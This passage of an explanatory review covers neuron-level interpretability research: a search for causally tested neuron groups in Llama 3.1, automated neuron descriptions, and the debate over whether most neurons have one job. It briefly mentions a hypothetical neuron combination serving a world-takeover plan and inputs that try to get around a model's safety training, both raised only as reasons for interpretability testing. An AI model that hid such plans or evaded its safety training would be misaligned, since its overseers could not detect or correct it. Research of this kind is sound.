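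## Neuron groups found in ten million ordinary prompts

In November 2026, Shilov et al. searched ten million prompts for groups of neurons that repeatedly affect the same predictions, tested the groups by ablation, and then worked out what each group does. Arora et al. and Feucht et al. had started by choosing a skill and then looked for its neurons. Shilov et al. reversed this order to avoid assuming that a model divides its work the way people do.

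This assumption can fail. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) starts from named cognitive skills and links them to the parts of Llama models that matter on datasets for those skills. It then groups the skills by the parts they share, and the groups do not match categories such as memory or social cognition. The MIT study of four domains found a much closer match, but it used neurons and larger models.

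Shilov and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the model in which Feucht and colleagues had found 28 neurons for addition. About 95% of the prompts were ordinary text, half of it from educational web pages, a quarter from English Wikipedia and a quarter from web pages about mathematics. The other prompts, about 470,000, targeted behaviours the researchers expected to find, such as function words in four languages, source code and quiz questions, so the search still depended partly on human choices.

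### Linking neurons that matter together

For each prompt, the researchers scored every neuron at the last token by activation times gradient and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They left out the last two of the 32 layers, where the scores were less concentrated in a few neurons. They therefore kept 150 of the 430,080 neurons in the remaining 30 layers for each prompt.

They then built a graph, a network in which each node is a neuron. To decide which neurons to link, they counted the prompts on which both were among the top five of their layers. This count alone is misleading, because two neurons that are often in the top five will meet often by chance. The researchers therefore converted it into a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds the chance level. If two neurons are in the top five on n₁ and n₂ of N prompts, chance alone should produce about n₁n₂/N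 shared prompts. For neurons that are not too common, a simple version of the score is

z = (shared prompts − n₁n₂/N) / √(n₁n₂/N)

Three invented pairs show how this works with ten million prompts:

| Pair | Prompts for each neuron | Shared prompts expected by chance | Actual shared prompts | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 40 | 400 | 57 |
| B | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,400 | 1.3 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.1 | 3 | 9.2 |

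Shilov and colleagues linked two neurons if z was at least 8 and they shared at least five prompts. Only pair A meets both conditions. Pair B shares 250 times as many prompts as pair A, but that is hardly more than chance would produce. Pair C shares fewer than five.

A high z-score shows that an association is real, but not that it is strong. If pair B shared 103,000 prompts, z would be 9.5, even though that is only 3% more prompts than expected by chance. The next step removes many such weak associations.

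Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, also built networks from ordinary web text, using transcoder features in two small Gemma models. They linked features that are active together within each layer, whereas Shilov and colleagues linked neurons that influence the same predictions, even if the neurons are in different layers.

### Community detection

Community detection divides a graph into groups, called communities, whose members have stronger links with each other than with the rest. Shilov and colleagues judged possible divisions by the Constant Potts Model, which Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, proposed. The best division is the one with the highest value of

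H = the sum, over all groups, of [e − γ × n(n − 1)/2]

Here e is the total weight of the links inside a group, where each link's weight is its z-score, n is the number of neurons in the group, and n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. The formula subtracts γ for every pair, linked or not, so a group scores above zero only if the average weight over all its pairs, counting unlinked pairs as zero, is greater than γ.

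Suppose three neurons have links of 300 with each other, and a fourth has a link of 100 with each of them. Adding the fourth neuron to the group raises e by 300 and creates three new pairs. With γ = 64, the penalty for these pairs is 192, so the neuron is added. With γ = 128, the penalty is 384, so it is left out. Larger values of γ therefore give smaller, more strongly linked groups.

Modularity, an older criterion, depends on the size of the whole network and can merge small groups when the network is large. The Constant Potts Model avoids this problem, which matters when researchers are looking for groups of six neurons among hundreds of thousands.

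There are too many possible divisions to try them all, so Shilov and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm, which Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2019) developed in *From Louvain to Leiden* to find good divisions quickly. It starts with every node in its own group and moves nodes between groups as long as this raises H. It then checks whether any group should split, treats each resulting group as a single node, and repeats. The Leiden algorithm guarantees that every group is connected, whereas up to 16% of the groups found by the older Louvain algorithm consisted of pieces with no link between them.

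No single γ suits every behaviour, so Shilov and colleagues ran the algorithm with six values, from 32 to 1,024, and pooled the groups. They kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

Shilov and colleagues also removed 17 neurons they call "always on" from the groups because each was in the top five on more than 20% of prompts. By chance, a neuron would be there on 0.03% of prompts. Such neurons probably serve many skills at once, like the keystone neurons without which models failed every benchmark. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar collapse after as few as three neurons were masked in models with billions of parameters. Nobody has shown that these are the same neurons as the 17, and Shilov and colleagues did not test the effect of ablating the 17.

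### Three tests on new prompts

The researchers tested the groups on 8.9 million prompts that they had not used to build the graph. They tested a group on a prompt only if at least one of the group's neurons was among the top five in its layer on that prompt.

All the tests measure how much an ablation changes the model's probabilities for the next token. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(t) is the probability of token t in the intact model and q(t) is its probability after the ablation, then

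KL = the sum, over all tokens t, of p(t) × ln(p(t)/q(t))

KL is zero if the probabilities don't change, and it has no upper limit. The tokens the model originally expected become less likely by an average factor of e^KL, where the average is a geometric mean weighted by the original probabilities. A KL of 0.7 means they lost about half their probability, and a KL of 0.2 means they lost about 18%.

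For a chosen set of layers, a group has to pass three tests:

| Test | Neurons set to zero in those layers | KL must be |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity of the group | the group | at least 0.7 |
| Necessity of the layers | all except the "always on" neurons | at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | all except the group and the "always on" neurons | at most 0.2 |

Suppose the intact model gives "are" a probability of 90% and "is" 10%. The group passes if "are" falls to about 33% or less in the first two tests but stays at about 62% or more in the third.

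A neuron group in layers 2, 5 and 8 can pass the test in all three layers, in layers 2 and 5, in layers 5 and 8, or in any single layer. A group that passes accounts only for what the tested layers contribute to the prediction.

All three tests set activations to zero, which can affect different neurons differently. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines neurons that distinguish true from false statements. If one such neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, the neutral value is 2, halfway between them, so setting the activation to zero goes past neutral and past the value for "false". For a neuron with activations of 1 and −1, zero is exactly neutral. Setting a neuron to zero can therefore do more than remove its information. This probably makes the two necessity tests easier to pass and the sufficiency test, which sets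 thousands of neurons to zero at once, harder.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The researchers' main example is a group that makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's most likely next word is "essential", with a probability of 75%. Without the group, it is "crucial", with a probability of 33%. The new word fits the meaning of the sentence but not the article "an". Antverg and Belinkov's standard requires an intervention to cause this kind of error, changing one property of the answer and leaving the rest alone.

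The full group passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". This shows that the group rarely passes on other prompts, but not how often the group matters when a prompt ends in "an". Shilov and colleagues therefore took a random sample of 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them. They focused on six of the group's neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Together, these layers have 86,016 neurons, four of which are "always on".

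| Neurons set to zero | Number | Median KL | Average change in the probability of the intact model's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | 6 | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All in the six layers except the four "always on" neurons | 86,012 | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All in the six layers except the six and the four | 86,006 | 0.053 | 0.08 |

A KL of 4.99 means the expected words became about 150 times less likely, while a KL of 0.053 means they lost only about 5% of their probability. Setting six random neurons to zero left most predictions nearly unchanged. Ten neurons are actually active in the last row, but the row above it shows that the four "always on" neurons are not enough by themselves.

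Removing only the six neurons does more damage than removing them along with almost all the other neurons in their layers. Presumably some of the other neurons favour words that do not fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

Removing the six neurons made little difference on a small share of the prompts. These prompts include common expressions such as "to give you an", where the model can predict "example" from the phrase alone.

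### Why ablating one neuron at a time can mislead

The researchers then tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts that the group had passed. In each test, they also set the other neurons in the six layers to zero, except the "always on" ones.

| Neurons of the group still active | Average KL |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
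| only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| all except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| all except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| none | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest, since it preserves most of the prediction by itself. Removing any one of the six neurons, including this one, has almost no effect, but removing all six ruins the prediction. Someone who ablated them only one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

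Shilov and colleagues describe the neurons in the group as voting, with votes that are unequal but partly interchangeable. The other neurons in the six layers were inactive, so they could not have compensated for a removed neuron. The figures therefore do not show exactly what removing one neuron would do in an otherwise intact model.

The redundancy may come partly from the way a model turns logits into probabilities. Suppose six neurons each add 2 to the logits of all words that start with a vowel, and that with all six active these words have a combined probability of 99.99%. Without one neuron, the probability is still 99.9%, and KL is below 0.001. Without four, it is 73%, and without all six it is 5%, with a KL of about 3. Removing the first few neurons barely changes the probability, even though all six contribute equally and none changes when another is removed. Measuring the change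 in the logits as well as KL would show how much of the redundancy in the real group comes from this effect.

Later parts of a model can also soften the effect of an ablation. In four models, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that carry more than half of the model's judgement on whether a statement is true. They then examined 81 later components, such as neurons, chosen because their output weights favour or suppress words for truth or falsehood. Of these, 52 work against the main neurons even in the intact model. When the researchers weakened the main neurons' signal, this opposition weakened too, so the answer changed less than it would have otherwise. The response was close to proportional:

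contribution of the later component = its own part + g × strength of the main signal

Here g is a fixed number, which is negative for the 52 components. They respond to the main signal in the same way all the time, although from the outside they seem to start compensating when something breaks. Such components could also be active in the layers after the "an" group, which remained active in the tests.

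*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for hidden backups by ablating in two stages. It first removes the main circuit for a behaviour, then looks for components that seemed unimportant before but now affect the result.

Not every group is redundant. One group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware posing as "Delta.exe", the intact model assigns nearly all probability to "Delta" as the next token, but without the group it predicts "location". Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the average KL from 0.05 to 7.37, making the expected tokens roughly 1,500 times less likely. Ablating neurons one at a time would have found it easily.

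### How many predictions the groups account for

At least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts. A single group passed in at least four layers on 8.7% of them, and in at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Most groups are small, and those with at most 16 neurons cover 6.7% of the prompts.

Six values of γ together covered considerably more prompts than the best single value, 256, which covered 5.7%. A run with 14 values covered only 0.1 percentage points more than the six. The researchers chose the six values using the same prompts they used to measure coverage, but they would have chosen the same six using the prompts from which they built the graph.

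Some groups would pass the tests by chance, because the researchers tested thousands of groups, in many combinations of layers and on millions of prompts. To estimate how many, they shuffled the neurons among the groups within each layer, keeping each group's size and layers and the number of times each neuron occurred. In a smaller run based on one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered 2.9% of prompts and the real ones 9.9%. Roughly seven of the ten percentage points depend on having the right neurons together.

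Some shuffled groups probably pass because one neuron can sometimes account for a layer's whole contribution. Any group containing that neuron will then pass in that layer, whatever its other members. Such cases are still evidence that few neurons matter, but not that the groups are meaningful. Shuffled groups should rarely pass in many layers at once, so a shuffled baseline for four or twelve layers would make the figures of 8.7% and 3.3% easier to judge. Shilov and colleagues give only the baseline for one layer.

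### Mostly phrases and single words

To get an overview of what the groups do, the researchers used a language model to classify the 5,281 groups that were found with γ = 256 and passed on at least ten new prompts. For each group, the classifier received up to 100 of these prompts, with the predictions before and after ablation, and chose from a list of behaviours that the researchers had written.

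| Behaviour | Share of groups | Share of the prompts these groups cover |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing or favouring particular tokens | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing parts of words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

More than 60% of the groups deal with phrases or single tokens. For example, one group of six neurons promotes "each" when "other" should follow, and two neurons in layer 29 keep the model from overusing "fraction". Removing these two neurons raised the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from 21% to 74%. These functions are reusable, but most are too narrow to count as skills in the way that addition and verb agreement do.

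The grammar groups are few but apply widely. Besides the "an" group, they include nine neurons that help determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there". Without them, the model continues "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" with "is". Another group, in the first seven layers, detects the plural ending -s. After "some NGOs", the intact model's top prediction is "are", but without the group it is "leaders", as if the text were "some NGO".

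About 195 groups are for retrieval and computation, including arithmetic, copying and the recall of facts. These groups come closest to the skills in the earlier studies. All the groups found with γ = 256 together cover only 5.7% of prompts, so those for retrieval and computation cover less than 0.2%, about one prompt in 600.

Some of these groups are nevertheless good evidence for skills that a model reuses. A group of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 supports multiplication and division in plain calculations, prime factorisations and conversions from kilometres to miles. After "799 = 17 x", the intact model correctly answers 47, but without the group it answers 43. The researchers here did not have to think of unit conversion in advance, whereas Feucht and colleagues had to think of months and weekdays as cases where a model might add.

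Neurons for different behaviours also tend to appear at different depths. Neurons for particular tokens are most common in the last layers studied, and neurons for grammar are more common from layer 18 onwards. Neurons for retrieval and computation are most common between layers 17 and 22, a range that includes the layer with the known addition neurons. The researchers treat the classification as a rough guide because the labels may be wrong or too broad.

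### Activation, gradient or both

Most earlier methods ranked neurons by their activations. Shilov and colleagues compared eight scores in the smaller run. For each score, they built new groups from the top five neurons per layer and tested them the same way. The table gives the share of about 850,000 ordinary prompts covered by the best 10,000 groups.

| Score | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient for the model's first choice | 9.94% |
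| Standardised activation × gradient for the first choice | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the token that actually follows | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient for the margin between the top two choices | 8.74% |
| Gradient only | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the neuron's output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation only | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation only | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

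All scores ignore the sign. A standardised activation measures how unusual a value is for its neuron. The 9.94% also shows that the main run's high coverage does not depend on testing the special prompts for code, quizzes and the like, since the 850,000 included none of these.

Groups based only on activations do no better than shuffled ones, probably because many of the neurons that are highly active at the last token have little influence on the next token. They may carry information that the model needs at later positions or does not use at all. A less likely explanation is that the same few neurons are highly active on almost every prompt, since standardising should correct for this and it did not help. Groups based only on the gradient do much better, but they also include neurons that could change the prediction but are barely active on that prompt.

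The comparison somewhat favours gradients, because the tests measure how setting activations to zero changes the prediction, and activation times gradient estimates that same change. The groups still had to pass the tests on new prompts, so the result is not circular.

The result also does not show that correlating activations with a label fails. The activation scores in the table rank neurons by the size of their activation on one prompt, while Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues measured how activations vary with a label or the loss across many inputs. None of the eight scores ranks neurons by that variation. For example, a neuron whose activation is always close to 0.3 on favourable reviews and 0.1 on unfavourable ones would have nearly perfect predictivity, but it would never be among the five most active neurons in its layer.

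Researchers could make a direct comparison using the "an" group. They could rank neurons by how well their activation correlates with a label for whether the prompt ends in "an", then run the three tests on the top six. This ranking would probably also select neurons that merely recognise the word, and the tests would show whether the six include enough of the important neurons.

### Recovering the addition neurons

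To check the score itself, Shilov and colleagues tried to recover the addition neurons that an earlier study had found in layer 18. Three of the paper's five authors had also worked on that study. The check needed no training, only the activations and gradients on 256 questions of each type. The researchers averaged each neuron's score over the questions and took the top 40 in the layer.

| Questions about | Known neurons | Known neurons in the top 40 | Share recovered |
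|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 28 | 17 | 60.7% |
| Hours | 26 | 20 | 76.9% |
| Months | 16 | 13 | 81.3% |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 | 93.3% |

Forty neurons chosen at random from the layer would include fewer than 0.1 of the 28 on average, so the agreement is far beyond chance. The role of the other neurons in the top 40 (23 of them for sums) is less clear. Some may contribute to the answer in ways that the earlier method could not detect, and Feucht and colleagues suspected that they had missed some neurons.

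The check is stronger evidence for the score than for the whole method, because it averages over curated questions of a known type, whereas the search used the top five neurons on each prompt. The search did find a group of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 that supports addition in ordinary text. For example, after "43 active cases (40 at the border and", the intact model predicts "three", but without the group it predicts "four".

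### What the method can miss

The search covers only the last token of each prompt. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the numbers where they occur and others may add them at the equals sign, and the method can find only the second kind. Skills that take many steps, such as following an argument over several sentences, are especially likely to involve earlier tokens.

At each value of γ, every neuron belongs to only one group. If a neuron serves two skills, the algorithm has to put it in one skill's group or merge the two groups. Pooling the groups from six values of γ helps a little, because the same neuron can then belong to different groups.

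The method also favours frequent behaviours, since two neurons are linked only if they matter together on enough prompts. Shilov and colleagues speculate that models may really have small groups of neurons dedicated to frequent tasks that need a precise answer, such as closing brackets, because this reduces interference from other tasks. They cannot separate this explanation from the bias of the search with their data. For the same reason, the 10.3% is not an upper limit. The remaining prompts may depend on many neurons, or on small groups the search missed.

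All of these results come from one model, and none of the three tests measures specificity. The "an" group passes almost only on prompts that end in "an", but a group passes a prompt only if it is both necessary and sufficient for the prediction. Removing the group's six neurons could also harm predictions for which they are not sufficient, and the count would not include those prompts. Ablating the group on random prompts that do not end in "an" would show how often this happens.

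## Describing neurons in words, and the dispute over whether each has one job

Shilov and colleagues first found groups of neurons that matter and then asked what each group does. Hundreds of thousands of single neurons are too many to describe by hand, so researchers have language models write the descriptions. The models work from natural text, usually the passages in a large collection on which a neuron is most active. In 2023, this method left nearly all the neurons of one model unexplained. But in October 2026, a researcher behind that result argued that most neurons have a single job, and others disputed what the claim means and how to test it.

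### Description, simulation and score

Suppose a neuron activates most strongly in "the ticket cost twelve dollars", "a loan of two million euros" and "a fine of 90 pounds". One language model, the describer, reads these passages with the activation at each token and writes "names of currencies". A second model, the simulator, gets only this description and some new text, and predicts the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

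The table shows eight invented test tokens. The last column has the predictions for a different description.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "names of currencies" | Predicted from "units after a number" |
|---|---|---|---|
| paid ten **dollars** | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| a gift of 50 **euros** | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| two **pounds** of flour | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| ran six **miles** | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| the **bank** on the corner | 0 | 2 | 0 |
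| over **the** hill | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| along the **river** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ate **quickly** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first description scores 0.60 and the second 0.98. This neuron responds to units of all kinds, and its three strongest passages happened to be about money. But if the test text had left out the flour and the miles, "names of currencies" would also have scored 0.98, so a score depends on the test text as well as the description.

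Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced this procedure at OpenAI in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 describe the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions captured more than half of the variance (a correlation above about 0.7) for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce trained smaller models to describe neurons. They generated many candidate descriptions for each neuron, used a simulator to find the best ones, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write similar descriptions. This model described every neuron in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and its descriptions scored about as well as those of human experts on automatic measures.

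Simulating every token takes a lot of compute, so many researchers now use a simpler test. In *Sparse Transformer*, a small version of GPT-4o described each of 100 random neurons from the contexts that activated it most strongly. It then used the description to classify 20 new examples, ten on which the neuron was active and ten on which it was inactive. Average accuracy was 0.866 for the sparse model. This was 43% higher than for a dense model with the same loss, which implies that the dense model scored about 0.61, only a little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

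### What a high score leaves open

A neuron's strongest activations are a small and sometimes atypical part of its range. In an extreme case, the top examples for Gurnee and colleagues' "prime factors" neuron were mostly fragments of German words. The classification test can have the same problem, because *Sparse Transformer* picks its active examples in proportion to their activation strength and so mostly tests strong activations.

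A neuron can also score well while responding to very different kinds of text. *DUNE* (2026) divides the neurons of a small Gemma model into more specific subunits. One neuron with an automatic score of 0.93 responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Another, with a score of 0.79, responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied two stricter tests to GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. The first checked whether a neuron is active on all texts that refer to the described concept and on no others. The second intervened on activations to see whether the neurons pass the concept on to the model's answer. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates in the first test, and the interventions in the second had little or no effect. Redundancy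 among neurons may explain part of the second result. Removing one neuron from the "an" group also changed almost nothing, even though an accurate description of that neuron would mention "an".

In the comparison of sparse autoencoders on trained and random transformers mentioned earlier, explanation scores were similar for both in many settings. One possible reason is that text contains many things that each occur rarely, and a random network preserves much of this structure. For example, a feature of a random network may respond reliably to "river", and a describer will correctly write "the word river". The description scores highly because it fits, even though the network has learned nothing. That experiment covered autoencoder features, but the RoBERTa with random weights also had informative neurons, so neuron descriptions need to be compared with those from a random network too.

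### Cammarata's argument

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project behind the 1.7% and now works at the startup Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence for superposition. He thinks networks seldom pack unrelated things together for lack of space. He thinks a neuron's meanings are usually related because they grew out of one another during training, a process he calls recursive generalization. In one of his examples, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy".

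The most famous polysemantic neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an early image model, and responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These further cases matter because almost any two things have something in common, so a description devised to fit both proves little until it predicts new cases.

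Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% are in the new version, which has the same size and training data. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small ones covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not start combining unrelated things. This is good evidence that superposition isn't why the original model's last layer was hard to interpret.

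It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent a huge number of word combinations. Cammarata would have to show, for instance, that the many phrases that activate one of Gurnee and colleagues' compound-word neurons are related. He does describe a language-model neuron that he could not explain at first, in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) on his blog thezvi. The neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses, and when he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

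### Three percentages and the poles of a neuron

For language models, the debate has centred on three figures:

| Model | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | 1.7% | neurons whose description predicted more than half of the variance in their activation |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | about 70% | neurons in a random sample of 500 that have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | about 90% | neuron poles that have one main job, often with small related offshoots |

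Of the remaining poles in Qwen3-32B, about 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata and his colleagues do not yet understand 2% to 4%.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) explains that a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. When a gated neuron's gate is open, its activation has the same sign as u · x. The example neuron in the first section had an activation of 3.52 for the token vector (1, 2) and added (0.35, −1.06). For a token with x = (−5, 6), the gate value is again 2, but u · x is −2, so the activation is −3.52 and the neuron adds the exact opposite, (−0.35, 1.06). The positive and negative poles can respond to very different texts, so it makes sense to describe them separately.

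However, counting poles instead of neurons makes the result look better. If every neuron had one job at its positive pole and an unrelated job at its negative pole, 100% of poles would have one job but no neuron would. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs may differ. This hardly matters for GPT-2 XL, whose activation function never goes below about −0.17.

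The rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools and a different question, not from better models, since both figures concern the same model. A neuron with one obvious meaning fails the 2023 test if its description does not predict how strongly it responds to each token, and a description that lists two unrelated meanings could pass. The newer figure has little sampling error, about 4 percentage points either way for a random sample of 500, but a person or model still has to judge what counts as one meaning. Mowshowitz considers the work an important update but also says that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

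Cammarata acknowledges much of this. He calls the language-model audits preliminary and says the percentage depends on what one counts as one thing and how far one looks into weak activations. A "Titanic" neuron, for instance, activates strongly on text about the ship and weakly on text about voyages and steam engines. For strong activations in the small sets he examined more closely, he reports about 97% non-arbitrary mixtures. He also opposes using the same threshold for all neurons because, he argues, each has its own natural range.

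That position makes the claim harder to check. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) says the field moved away from reading neurons directly partly because readings had no stated threshold and did not carry over from one study to the next. It proposes declaring beforehand which texts a reading covers, in what unit, and under what conditions researchers may use it. The 90% figure would mean more if the audit had set such rules and several people had applied them to the same neurons.

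### Objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. According to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026), he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The history of the "do it yourself" neuron, for example, explains why the letters "iy" and the phrase share a neuron, but someone who sees the neuron activate still can't tell which of the two was in the text. Related meanings can therefore make a neuron's activity as hard to interpret as unrelated meanings do.

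Nanda's other worry, reported in the Hindustan Times, is that people may understand some of what a neuron does without ever being sure they have the complete picture. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The difficulty is real, because GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a perfect description of every neuron would not show what any pair does together. Superposition is also a claim about combinations of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results give it some support, because they could often identify two-word phrases from transcoder features but hardly ever from single neurons. Many neurons could therefore have one main meaning even if some of the model's information can be read only from groups of neurons.

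*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, includes two harsher verdicts on the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who co-wrote the 2023 tests that most GPT-4 descriptions failed, said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because recognising what a neuron mostly responds to is a small part of understanding how a model computes its answers. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

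### The technical follow-up

On 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. All five authors, including Cammarata, are from Goodfire. They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and reported three main results.

The first is that most activations hardly matter. In each layer, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. At that rate, a loss of 2.0 would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. So a description that omits a neuron's weak activations loses little on average, though a few predictions may still be seriously damaged. This result is compatible with that of Shilov and colleagues, whose groups did no better than shuffled ones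 when they selected neurons by activation alone. They kept only five neurons per layer, and the neurons that determine a prediction can easily be among the top 320 without being among the top five.

For the second result, Tigges and colleagues compared a neuron's activations by their causes and effects instead of by what the texts have in common. For strong activations, they traced which earlier neurons drive the neuron and which later neurons use its output. They grouped these small circuits by similarity and called each group a mode. Two texts that look unrelated belong to the same mode if they activate the neuron through the same inputs and with the same effects. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

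This partly answers Nanda's complaint about loose definitions, because the model's connections now help determine what belongs together. Some judgement is still needed, since any method of grouping has to set how similar two circuits must be. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really are polysemantic, a more moderate conclusion than the essay's title suggests.

Their third result concerns descriptions. AI research agents ran experiments on each neuron, such as trying out new inputs, and then described it in words. The researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

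- A judge model used the description to decide whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's activations token by token, and the simulated values replaced the real ones. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be repaired at all.
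- A model wrote new text from the description. Some of it activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the first test fairly easy. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of 100, and the judge is right about 95% of both the active and the inactive passages. Among 10,000 passages, it would find 95 of the 100 active ones but also flag 495 inactive ones, so only about 16% of the passages it flagged would be active. A description as poor as "names of currencies" in the first example could also do well against random text, so near misses would be a better test.

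The second test is more convincing because it measures how the simulated values affect the rest of the model. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and a perfect substitute could undo 0.008, a score of 73% would mean that the values simulated from the description undid about 0.006. This is progress, since Potts and his co-authors had found little or no causal effect for neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions, but it applies only to strong activations.

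### Other models and unusual text

All of these figures come from one model. inneratom-ai repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, finding how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, someone would have to read that many descriptions to explain a single prediction.

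The Goodfire figure of 7.8% is much lower partly because it leaves out the shared expert, a part of the layer that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share to 12%.

The experts' neurons may also look clean partly because the router sorts the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead, and the neurons then looked almost as selective. Herbst and colleagues' comparison of experts with dense layers has a similar weakness. inneratom-ai had not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. They have announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

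Another reply concerns the texts the results rest on. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that, in novel situations, an explanation should tell us more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt does. The proposed tests include nonsense, patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. A neuron that tracks one thing on ordinary web pages may do something else on these inputs, which matter to researchers who want to anticipate dangerous behaviour.

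### One meaning is not one skill

A description of the texts that activate a neuron can miss what the neuron adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore looked at neurons' effects on the output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 promotes the token "John" both in a question about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Transluce's description of this neuron does not mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in effect it adds only the opposite of its output vector.

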